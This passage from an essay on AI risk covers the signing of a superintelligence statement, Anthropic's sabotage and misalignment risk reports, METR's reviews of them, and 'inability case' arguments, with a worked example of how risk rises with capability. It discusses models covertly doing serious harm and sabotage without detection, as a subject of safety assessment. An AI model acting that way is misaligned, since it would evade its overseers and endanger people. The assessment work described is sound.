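Bengio and Russell signed both. Musk, who had paid for the institute's first research grants, didn't sign the second, and neither did the heads of the leading AI companies, which would have to obey it. The new supporters came largely from outside the field and included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the second statement, compared with several thousand for the first in 2015.

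The word "superintelligence" is only part of the reason for this. The statement doesn't say how likely extinction is, and someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could sign without giving anything up, but a company trying to build superintelligence would have to stop.

### Risk assessments that rest on limited capability

People who assess the risk of a particular model have to discuss its capability, although a research agenda can leave the subject out. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., 2025) described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low.

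Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then makes claims about the models' goals and the company's safeguards. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so its conclusion depends on something like DeepMind's continuity assumption.

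Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

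Shah and colleagues use the term "inability case" for this type of argument, that a system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. In 2025 they warned that such arguments might soon stop working for misalignment. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The total risk is 0.01%. If the next model is just as likely to try but has a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, or 200 times as high. The company's alignment tests could still give the same results for both models.

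Assessors who judge a model safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe also need good measurements of its capabilities. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If both trends continue, the main reason for thinking the models safe will become weaker and harder to check.

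In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. She adds that several researchers and industry leaders now consider the danger urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. She links to statements that include ones by Amodei and Christiano, who co-wrote a 2016 paper that took no position on how fast AI would advance.
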